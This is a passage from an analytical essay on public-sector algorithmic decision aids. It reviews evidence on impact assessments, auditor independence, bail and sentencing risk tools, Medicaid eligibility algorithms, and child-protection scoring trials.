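A worse way to reach Level II is to not know the answers to risk questions. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer. If the same department had taken too few precautions to earn the discount, but did not know the answers to risk questions worth eight points, it would score 82, or 49 per cent. Someone could catch this, because the Secretariat oversees compliance and departments should have documents ready to back up their answers, but the scoring rule itself still gives a department lighter duties for knowing less about its own system.

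Irene's problem would probably have gone undetected as well. A department could truthfully answer that its earnings data came from the tax authority and still not know what happened when an employer filed a correction. The Government of Canada acknowledges that risks are hard to anticipate fully during development, and it requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes.

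There is little evidence on compliance. An early press report, cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, found only one submitted assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. By August 2024, more than four years after the duty began, departments had published 22 (World Privacy Forum, 2024). The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half concerned systems at the immigration department. It also reports that IT departments often ran the early assessments, and that officials thought the quality improved once legal and policy specialists took part.

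The 22 published assessments might cover nearly all the systems that needed one or only a small fraction of them. Calculating a compliance rate would require a full list of the systems the directive covers, and the government has had trouble producing even a general list of its AI. According to the OECD, it built an early version of a federal AI register from sources including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. In November 2023, an MP asked whether anyone had been found in breach of the directive and what the consequences were (openparliament.ca, 2023), which suggests that this information was not easy to find either. The number of published assessments also doesn't show whether any of them led a department to change or abandon a system.

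In 2022, Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat staff proposed requiring departments to release assessments before launch and publish summaries of peer reviews. The directive now requires early release of the assessments, which at least gives outsiders a chance to object before the first refusals go out.

### Audits as cover

Edwards and Veale warned that the assessments and certificates they proposed could create "more form-filling jobs and ticked boxes" while the systems stayed the same. Privacy seals were a bad precedent. Companies such as TrustE had for years vouched for compliance with Safe Harbor, an agreement on transferring data from the EU to the US, before the EU's top court struck it down in 2015.

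An honest audit result can also provide cover if the audit tested for the wrong problem. Clearview AI advertised that its system was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method developed by the American Civil Liberties Union. But the legal actions against the company concerned where it got its photographs of faces, which no accuracy test could justify. Irene's agency could also commission an audit comparing men with women, pass it, and go on refusing people whose employers had filed corrections. Green's complaint about human reviewers applies here too, because an audit that reassures the public without finding the fault leaves claimants worse off than no audit.

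For this reason, Raji and colleagues would have a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or pay auditors from a central fund. Policymakers have often left the choice to the operator. The European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act counted auditors as "independent" even if the company chose and paid them, and a New York City proposal on hiring tools did not specify who would select the auditor.

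The best evidence for using independent auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. The rules already required qualified teams and limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet plants could often buy an audit for less than it cost to take the pollution readings, so some auditors presumably never took them.

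Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. Half got a randomly assigned auditor, paid at a fixed rate from a central fund. A separate team made unannounced visits to recheck about a fifth of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audit reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 per cent less likely to make such a false report.

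The trial tested these changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It suggests that certificates and rotation, which Gujarat already had, are weak protection when the client chooses and pays the auditor. It is less certain whether the result applies to decision aids. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later, but checking an audit of benefit refusals means deciding the claims again. That would be slower and more expensive, though an agency could do it for a small random sample.

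An independent auditor can do little without access to the data. Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing, and they found that audit systems in other fields, from nursing homes to company accounts, all give auditors some confidential information. NIST's controlled interface shows that a company can let someone test a model without handing over the code. To audit a decision aid, an auditor would also need the agency's records of what officials decided and the power to ask claimants for evidence.

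Someone also has to act on the findings. Raji and colleagues recommend a register of audit results, open to the public or to people with an approved request, but the evidence on publicity is mixed. One study found that publishing food inspection results improved compliance, while others found that similar schemes did not work. The American board that inspects audit firms uses publicity as a threat, and publishes certain criticisms only if the firm fails to fix the problem within twelve months. In Gujarat the threat was closure or a fine. Duflo and colleagues found that plants with the new auditors cut their pollution, with the cuts concentrated among the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

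## The case for following the tool more closely, and the case for not using it

An appeal or audit usually begins after an official has acted on a score. Some people think the problem starts earlier, but they propose opposite remedies. Some argue that officials make decisions worse when they depart from good tools, so agencies should get them to do so less often. Others argue that some tools have faults that no appeal, audit or careful official can make up for, so agencies should not use those tools at all.

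### Why a program is easier to test than a person

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, start from the premise that discrimination is hard to prove when people make the decisions. A judge who jails a Black defendant and releases a similar white one can give a plausible reason for each decision, and may believe both reasons. Nobody can rerun the judge's decision with only the defendant's race changed to see whether it would differ.

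A program is different because someone has to specify its inputs and the outcome it predicts before it can run. A tester can then run the same file twice, changing one fact, or run thousands of old files and compare groups. At Irene's agency, a tester could enter her correct earnings and see whether her score drops from 0.81 to below the threshold. The official who refused her claim could only guess what they would have decided with the correct figure. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms, as organisations use them today, can increase the risk of discrimination, but they argue that the discrimination is easier to find.

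That advantage covers only the program's part of the decision. Suppose a tool recommends release equally often for Black and white defendants who pose the same risk, but judges override it more often when the defendant is Black. A test of the program alone would miss this disparity. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges frequently detain people whom a tool recommended releasing. An agency that wants the benefit of a testable tool therefore has to limit overrides, or at least make officials record their reasons. Green would instead have agencies test the tool and the official together before launch.

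### The bail simulation

The best-known evidence for relying more on algorithms comes from bail decisions. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to keep the person in jail until trial or release them, sometimes on conditions such as a cash payment. The hearing lasts two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated what would happen if an algorithm chose which defendants to release. The main difficulty is that nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers dealt with much of this problem by using the fact that cases were assigned more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency.

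Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100, and 15 miss court. Now suppose the ten defendants the algorithm rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90 are jailed too. If six of those ten were among the 18, 12 of the remaining 80 miss court, compared with the strict judge's 15. Both methods jail 20 people, and the comparison uses only outcomes that happened.

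In the researchers' simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the share of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. It could also reduce racial disparities at the same time.

In a review of this research in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that "crime" in these results mainly means failing to appear in court. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the researchers had to test a range of assumptions about them. The simulation also lets the algorithm make the final decision, which real courts do not. Most courts with a risk tool use a simple points score rather than the more complex kind of model in the simulation. Given one defendant who goes on to offend or miss court and one who does not, six common pretrial tools rank the pair correctly about 64 to 73 per cent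 of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The study is more persuasive about how judges go wrong. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent, and gave too much weight to the current charge. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it left out their inconsistency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. In that reanalysis, replacing judges' decisions only where they made systematic mistakes improved results, but the case for replacing every decision depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

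### Judges who override and judges who follow

The simulation compared an algorithm with judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) instead studied judges who already had a tool, in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. It compared each judge's results with what the tool would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants, so a judge did not look worse merely for being lenient.

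Judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent could have done better by tossing a coin. The remaining tenth beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, none of which the tool used, while the weaker judges gave more weight to race.

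A strict limit on overrides would therefore prevent many mistakes, but it would also stop the few judges who improve on the tool. Exempting those judges based on their backgrounds would be hard, because they had similar politics and years of experience to the others, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues leave open how to constrain the least skilled judges. Their study covered only 62 judges in one city, so the exact share who improve on the tool could easily differ elsewhere.

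In a 2024 RAND study, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues compared judges by how often they released defendants whom the tool recommended for release. Fifteen per cent of judges followed these recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, and 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges who followed them at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those with a low rate. Yet recidivism did not differ between defendants assigned to the two groups of judges, and racial disparities in detention fell as judges followed the tool more.

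Anwar and colleagues conclude that stricter judges could release more people with no effect on public safety. That seems plausible, provided the two groups of judges had similar defendants. But a judge who released everyone without looking at the score would count as following every recommendation to release. The study is therefore better evidence for leniency towards people the tool rates as safe than for following it when it recommends detention. Following the tool more closely could even make things worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first field trial of such a tool, its recommendations were harsher than the decisions of judges working alone and had more false alarms.

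*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons to keep the power to override: errors in the data and unusual facts about a case. Because Irene's file contained the doubled earnings, an official who always followed the program would have refused her, however accurate the program was on average.

### Tools that should not be used

Some critics think that how closely officials follow a tool hardly matters if the agency should not have bought it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises tools that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision on the prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight influential ones, including COMPAS, HireVue's hiring software and a program that helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide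 which families to investigate for child maltreatment.

Wang and colleagues identify seven recurring flaws that undermine developers' claims that such tools are accurate, fair and efficient. They would treat any such tool as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids these flaws.

Several of the flaws arise because an accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. The health company Optum's ImpactPro program predicts medical costs to pick patients for extra care. Someone who has trouble getting to a doctor may cost little and still be very ill, so the program can pick the wrong people even when its cost predictions are accurate. The decision can also change the outcome being predicted. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. If so, a judge who responds to a high risk score by setting high bail makes the predicted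 offense more likely.

The predictions themselves also have flaws. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 places. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. There may also be a limit to how well anyone can predict a person's life. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study to find out why such predictions are often surprisingly inaccurate (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024).

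The flaw most relevant to appeals is that a tool saves money by reducing staff time, but people need a way to contest its decisions, and a proper review takes staff time. An agency can keep all the savings only by making decisions hard to challenge. Wang and colleagues report that a Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often based on incorrect data and with no recourse.

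Some of these flaws are easier to fix than others. A court can set thresholds from local data, and a health programme can try to predict illness instead of cost, but neither can make a person's future much more predictable than it is. Wang and colleagues chose the eight tools for their impact, so the results do not show how common the flaws are in ordinary software. The definition also covers only predictions about the future, so the argument does not directly apply to Irene's program, which estimates whether she has undeclared income now.

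### One person, five eligibility rules

Upturn, an American research and advocacy group, goes further in one area of public benefits. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, can pay for help at home with tasks such as washing and dressing. To qualify, people must need the level of care a nursing home provides, but each state decides what that means. For *Calculated Need* (2025), Osman, Paul and Weil obtained the eligibility algorithms of four states and Washington, DC, all of which start from the same questionnaire.

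The researchers scored the answers of one person in Missouri under each set of rules. This person had had a stroke, was incontinent, lived with severe pain, and needed help with dressing and housework. Missouri had paid for the person's home care for years, then found them ineligible when it changed its algorithm.

| Jurisdiction | Result | How the rules scored the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Eligible | Matched one of four profiles of need |
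| Mississippi | Eligible | 87.5 points, with 50 needed |
| New Jersey | Ineligible | Matched none of three profiles |
| Missouri | Ineligible | 9 points, with 18 needed |
| Washington, DC | Ineligible | 7 points, with 9 needed |

This can happen without a programming error in any of the five algorithms. New Jersey's, for example, does not count help with shopping and housework, and Missouri's gives no points for needing only supervision to wash. Osman and colleagues conclude that the algorithms define whom a state is willing to pay for rather than measure need.

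Missouri's revisions show how far that line can move. Upturn and a legal aid organisation audited the first draft, from 2018, and found that it would cut off up to 66 per cent of people then eligible. A consultancy put the figure for a later draft at 19 per cent, and the state estimated 8 to 9 per cent for the version it fully introduced in October 2024. Osman and colleagues argue that an objective measure would have left a similar share eligible each time. That does not quite follow, because a state correcting a bad first draft could produce the same numbers.

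The minutes of meetings in Nebraska are stronger evidence. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (2025), by the same three researchers, reports that consultants there offered to adjust the algorithm so that fewer current recipients would qualify. A state can change the algorithm that applies a written regulation without inviting public comment, which it normally has to do before changing the regulation itself.

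Upturn argues that individual appeals are a poor main defence because winning one restores a person's care but leaves the algorithm unchanged for the next person. Legal aid lawyers spend their time on one denial after another, and many of their organisations are barred from bringing class actions. Upturn wants that effort to go into collective challenges, and eventually into a campaign for universal home care. It doesn't measure how many hours appeals take, or show that lawyers freed from them would win more by other means. Someone whose carer stops coming next week also needs a faster remedy than a campaign.

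### What each side can answer

Defenders of algorithms can reply that without a tool, judges deciding bail must still predict who will return to court, and may do so crudely. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule using only two factors best fit the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Limits on predictability apply to people too. An earlier experiment had found that members of the public predicted reoffending as well as algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result when they repeated it, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants did not learn after each answer whether they had been right, which is closer to a judge's position.

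Upturn's own work also supports the argument that algorithms are easier to test. Upturn could run one person's answers through five sets of rules because the rules were written down, which would have been impossible with five caseworkers' private judgements. The audit of Missouri's first draft also took place before the state had used the draft on anyone.

Upturn can answer that most of the rules can't be obtained. It requested records from all 50 states and got documents from fewer than half. It obtained only five algorithms, two of which were already public, and four states refused because of their vendors' commercial interests. Assessors with discretion can also be more generous than a written rule would allow. Missouri applies the same regulations to nursing homes but gives assessors there more freedom, so they can count needing help on the stairs, which the home-care questionnaire excludes.

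A better prediction helps only if the agency is predicting the right thing. Bail suits an algorithm unusually well, because the law specifies a few outcomes and a court records whether the defendant turned up. Even there, the tool may offer too few options. The better judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were much more likely to order treatment or counselling, which a recommendation to release or detain leaves out. In home care, no later event shows whether someone deserved help. The case for following the tool is therefore much stronger in bail than in home care, and it is weak wherever an agency cannot say what a correct decision would be.

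### The factual questions in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values. No study can settle how much help with washing should entitle a person to care at home, or how many missed court dates would justify jailing someone who would have turned up. But supporters of personal rights, of checks on whole systems, of closer adherence to tools and of abandoning them also disagree about facts:

- How often do officials follow decision aids, and do better decisions result? Limiting overrides matters only if officials often depart from the tool, whereas automation bias is a danger if they rarely do.
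- Do human reviewers catch the tool's errors without adding more of their own, and how much work does this take? Rights to human intervention depend on it, and Green doubts it.
- What share of wrongly treated people appeal, and how many of them win? A personal right corrects few decisions if most people never use it, as Edwards and Veale expect.
- Can people get the records they need to prove a decision wrong? Citron's improved notices depend on it.
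- Do operators change their systems after an audit? If they don't, checking the whole system may protect people no better than appeals.
- When one person wins, does the agency repair the fault for everyone else? Citron's case for fuller hearings depends on it, while Upturn reports that the algorithm stays the same.

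## Whether decision aids change what officials do

An official who agrees with a tool might have made the same decision without it. Irene's official refused her claim after seeing a score of 0.81, but the file also contained two earnings figures that did not match, and a colleague who had not seen the score might also have refused the claim. To measure a score's effect, researchers need similar cases that officials decided without one. A randomised trial provides them. Without a trial, researchers can compare decisions just before and just after a tool arrived, or decisions about people whose scores fell just above and just below a threshold.

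A decision aid can fail either because officials keep deciding as they did before, or because they decide differently but no one is better off. Field studies have found many cases of both.

### Advice that caseworkers left unopened

Caseworkers in Swiss employment offices can assign jobseekers to training courses and work programmes, and jobseekers who refuse can lose their benefits. Earlier research suggested that caseworkers chose programmes no better than chance would. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a 2005 experiment in which 21 offices tried out a statistical tool. For each jobseeker and each type of programme, the tool predicted how many of the next twelve months the person would spend in stable work. The researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers access to the predictions and left 137 without. The predictions covered 18,713 jobseekers,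 and the comparison group included another 16,677.

Caseworkers with access opened the predictions for only 37 per cent of their jobseekers. In Geneva they hardly opened any, so the researchers left Geneva out of most of the analysis. Elsewhere, caseworkers with access chose the option with the best prediction for 12 per cent of jobseekers, the same share as caseworkers without access, who could not know which option that was. Both sets of caseworkers chose an option from the tool's top group for 29 per cent of jobseekers.

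Caseworkers left some predictions unopened, but they must also have disregarded most of those they read. If they had followed half of the predictions they opened, and the other jobseekers had stayed at 12 per cent, the overall figure would have risen to about 26 per cent. Because the tool did not change caseworkers' choices, it had little chance of getting anyone into work sooner.

Behncke and colleagues suggest that caseworkers trusted their own experience too much. Many also had a different aim. In a survey, about 40 per cent of Swiss caseworkers said their main goal for low-skilled clients was to improve the clients' personal situation. Only 25 per cent said it was a quick return to work, which the law puts first. A prediction of months in work is not much use to a caseworker with a different goal, and caseworkers had no incentive to use it. In Canada, a similar tool never went into use.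 Staff who feared for their jobs resisted it, and there were worries about data security.

Behncke and colleagues conclude that leaving caseworkers completely free to ignore a tool is unlikely to work, at least in a pilot. US states, by contrast, have made referral automatic. Since 1994, they have ranked newly unemployed people by their risk of using up their benefits and referred those at the top to job-search services until the places run out. A randomized evaluation in Kentucky found that the system shortened the time people spent on benefits by 2.2 weeks. This shows that a score can have consequences when no official has to be persuaded to act on it, but not that the ranking was any good, because the 2.2 weeks includes the effect of the services themselves.

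### The same bail tool in two places

The Public Safety Assessment gives judges two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that a defendant will miss court and one for the risk of a new offence, plus a warning flag for violence. Each area sets its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation. Dane County, Wisconsin, and four counties in Utah have tested the tool by randomly selecting the cases in which the judge would see it.

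The Dane County trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that court officials responded to high scores. Among people with a score of 5 for new offences, officials released 45 per cent without cash bail when they had the tool and 58 per cent when they did not. Most of the additional people required to pay faced bail of $500 or less. But the two groups did not differ significantly in new offences (28 per cent with the tool and 27 per cent without), missed court dates, violent offences, days in jail or racial disparities.

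*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data. The Utah results, from *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), cover 9,855 first arrests. Judges in Utah decided from paper files without a hearing, and often had little more than the charges, the criminal record and a police officer's short account of the arrest. The table combines the counts and percentages in the two papers.

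| Share of all cases | Dane, without tool | Dane, with tool | Utah, without tool | Utah, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Judge released without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The tool recommended release about equally often in both places, but before seeing its recommendations, judges in Dane County were more lenient than the tool and judges in Utah were far harsher. In each place, when judges saw the recommendation, their decisions matched it in about six more cases per hundred. The changes in Dane County cancelled out, so the share of people released barely moved. In Utah the changes mostly favoured the defendant, and nearly 30 per cent more people avoided cash bail.

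The Dane County figures also show how easy it is to mistake agreement for influence. According to the table in Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decisions agreed with the tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time in cases where the judge had not seen them. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points and did not make the decisions more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report the 70 per cent as the rate at which judges with the tool followed its recommendations.

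Imai and colleagues use the Utah trial mainly to illustrate a statistical method, and they report rearrest rates separately for each combination of decision and recommendation. When those rates are combined, about 16 per cent of defendants were rearrested within two years without the tool and 17 per cent with it. The difference could easily be due to chance, although an increase of up to about two points is also possible. Utah's result is a gain for a defendant who would otherwise have had to find the bail money, even if the tool prevented no crime.

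### Effects that faded or went elsewhere

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared nonviolent offenders on either side of the cutoff for a recommendation to avoid prison or jail. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation evidently influenced judges, although fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to prison or jail got one.

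Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing offenders covered by the policy with those it did not cover, before and after the change. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores but longer ones to people with high scores, and the two balanced out. There was no robust evidence that crime fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

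Part of the explanation is that the tool gives young people higher scores because they reoffend more, while courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In simulations where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. A judge who refuses to jail a nineteen-year-old with a high score may understand the risk but think that other things matter more.

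The new guidelines for sex offenders allowed judges to go above the usual range for people with high scores, with no matching reduction for anyone else, yet sentences for sex offenders fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges were more lenient because a low score let them share the political blame if the person reoffended. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge more than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. This is only a hypothesis, but it would mean that a tool can change decisions without giving the judge new information about the defendant.

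Statewide averages can also hide differences between courts. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities across Virginia, but disparities did widen in the courts that responded to the scores most. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

A large Texas county introduced a bail tool overnight, which allowed Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, to compare cases before and after that date. Release without a financial bond rose by 6.5 per cent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither change lasted beyond two months. Evaluators who stopped after six weeks would have concluded that the policy succeeded in reducing detention. Violent crime before trial did not increase,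 though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* gives a more favourable account of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the Public Safety Assessment in June 2014. It cites a study of more than 60,000 people, which found that the county then used less money bail and released more people, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime. Arnold Ventures paid for the tool's development, so it is not a neutral source. The county also trained its judges, magistrates and court staff in the standards for release, and changed related policies at the same time. The tool may have contributed, but a county already trying to detain fewer people might have achieved much of this without it.

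### A child-protection trial with better results

The strongest evidence that a decision aid can improve people's lives comes from a large county in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have minutes for each report and investigate about 30 per cent. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool that gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of being taken into foster care within two years. For 17 months from November 2020, teams could see the scores only for randomly selected families. The study covers 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available.

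Grimon and Mills then checked statewide hospital records for the children. Children whose families were in the tool group had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. An index of six kinds of admission associated with maltreatment was also lower in that group.

The tool changed which families the teams investigated, but they did not investigate more families than before. They also did not become more likely to investigate when the score was high, so anyone who only compared scores with decisions would have concluded that the tool had no influence. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, those in the tool group later suffered less harm, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. When investigators visited, they found injuries on about 11 per cent of children in the tool group, compared with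 6 per cent in the other group.

These results are promising but uncertain. If the tool did nothing, a difference in injuries at least this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. The figure for the index is about 5 in 100, but the researchers had specified only its six components in advance, not how to combine them. Earlier versions of the paper also reported strong statistical evidence that the tool narrowed gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a software command, and the narrowing is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Teams also seem to have investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children without the tool but not with it, though only 170 children in the study were recorded as Black.

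One check supports the main finding. For 11 per cent of the children in the tool group, the team tried to look up the score but could not because the system was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as children in the comparison group, as one would expect if the score helped the others.

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams used a similar tool from the same developers. The teams discussed 207 reports, and a score was available for only some of them. The study found no statistical association between scores and decisions, and a high score changed the decision in only two cases. In one, a team had decided against investigating a report of physical abuse but reconsidered unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16.

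When a score matched what the team already thought, the workers said so and moved on. They said middling scores such as 8 or 12 didn't help with a yes-or-no decision, and one worker called them useless. When a score differed from their view, they looked for reasons to discount it. Some reasons were sound. For example, the tool did not take into account the report in front of them or a stepparent who had recently moved in. Other reasons were guesses about how the tool worked. Workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. Several workers had not read the training materials.

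The tool may have changed more than 1 per cent of decisions, because many of the 207 reports had no score to consider and the transcripts record a change of mind only if someone voiced it. In the other Colorado county, scores and decisions were just as unrelated, but the randomised comparison still found an effect.

### Why some tools help and others don't

Teams in the two Colorado counties saw the score at different times. In Douglas County, workers were instructed to finish the first discussion and reach an assessment before opening the tool, so they already had a decision to defend when they saw the score. In Grimon and Mills's county, someone read out the scores right after the team heard the allegation, before the discussion. Neither study tested the order, so it is only a plausible explanation, but an agency could easily try changing it.

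Optional use doesn't explain much by itself. The tool was optional in Switzerland, where caseworkers mostly left it unopened, and in the Colorado county Grimon and Mills studied, where teams mostly used it. Working in a team may have mattered more. A Swiss caseworker could ignore the predictions without colleagues noticing, whereas in the Colorado county one team member looked up the score in front of the others and another usually wrote it down. Grimon and Mills think the group setting helped keep the tool in use, though they could not show that larger teams prevented more harm. Douglas County also used teams, so working in a team is clearly not enough.

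A tool may also work best when it leaves out something that officials know. The child-protection tool summarised a family's history but left out the current allegation, and the workers knew this. When they could see the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a concern was new or old. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes or the discussion lasted more than fifteen minutes. The tool may have saved the team from piecing together years of records on everyone in a household, leaving more attention for the new report. A bail tool that adds up nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record saves a judge much less work.

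The tools also differed in how well they predicted. Given two children, only one of whom later went into foster care, the child-protection tool gave that child the higher score 76 per cent of the time, slightly better than the range for common bail tools. In Dane County, people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low scores, so officials who followed the tool closely would have gained little. In Virginia, even Stevenson and Doleac's own model explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending.

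A better prediction does little to change outcomes if the decision itself has little effect on them. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of people arrested in Dane County would behave differently depending on whether they had to pay bail. Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 5. With the tool, officials would require bail from about 130 more of them. If that deterred 5 per cent of those 130, six or seven fewer people would commit an offence, which is less than 1 per cent of the 1,000. With the 1,891 cases in the interim data, the margin of error on the rate of new offences is about four percentage points. A trial of roughly this size could not have detected such a small effect, although Griffin and colleagues say that the tool "simply had no effect".

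Risk scores are badly suited to finding that 5 per cent. Imai and colleagues point out that a score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone, not whether bail would change it. Two defendants may each have a 40 per cent risk of missing court, one because he forgets appointments and the other because he intends to flee. Bail might get only one of them to court, but a judge who follows the score will treat them the same. Child-protection workers may have avoided this problem by asking where a visit would help. Many of the children with the highest scores already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little.

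A trial's design can also hide an effect. In Dane County, the same officials decided some cases with the tool and others without it, so anything they learned from the tool could have affected their decisions in the comparison cases. The Swiss researchers randomised caseworkers instead of jobseekers for this reason. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how such design choices, together with judges' biases, alter the effect a trial measures.

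### At most modest effects in court

In a 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Experiments with members of the public are consistent with this. In one, participants who had predicted whether a defendant would reoffend changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Anwar and colleagues attribute the small effect on bail and detention to judges' freedom to ignore the recommendations.

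Weaker studies tend to report larger benefits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37 per cent lower with a risk tool. If half of defendants would otherwise be locked up, that would lower the share to about 39 per cent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, as Mecklenburg County did, and a before-and-after comparison then includes the effects of the other changes in its estimate of the tool's effect.

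An effect that is modest in percentage terms can still affect many people. In Utah, the tool spared about five more people in every hundred from cash bail, which would be roughly 500 people a year in a county with 10,000 annual arrests.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the evidence should calm fears of automation bias, because judges often override the tools and, in Virginia, relied on them less over time. This is reasonable for judges but less reassuring about benefit offices or lenders. Eiermann and colleagues note that judges have far more status and protection than most public servants. Judges are also freer to disagree than a clerk who has to sign 300 recommendations by the end of the day. None of these field studies tested a tool like the one in Irene's case, and the German banks in the SCHUFA dispute refused nearly everyone with a low score.

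### When the tool is not the cause

An official may make a harsher decision than the algorithm recommended, although most discussion of algorithmic decisions assumes that bad results come from the algorithm. In the Utah trial, judges who had the tool required cash bail or detention in about 76 per cent of cases. In 60 per cent of those, the tool had recommended release without bail. In those cases, an auditor who examined only the tool would find a recommendation in the defendant's favour and nothing to correct, so the defendant would do better to challenge the judge's reasons.

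Conversely, an audit may find a serious flaw in a tool that officials seldom open, as in the Swiss offices, and fixing it would change hardly any decisions. Legal rights can also depend on how much a tool affects a decision. The SCHUFA judgment applies when a lender draws strongly on a score, and Colorado's new law applies when a tool materially influences a decision. A single file rarely shows how strongly the official relied on the score, because nobody knows what the same official would have done without it.

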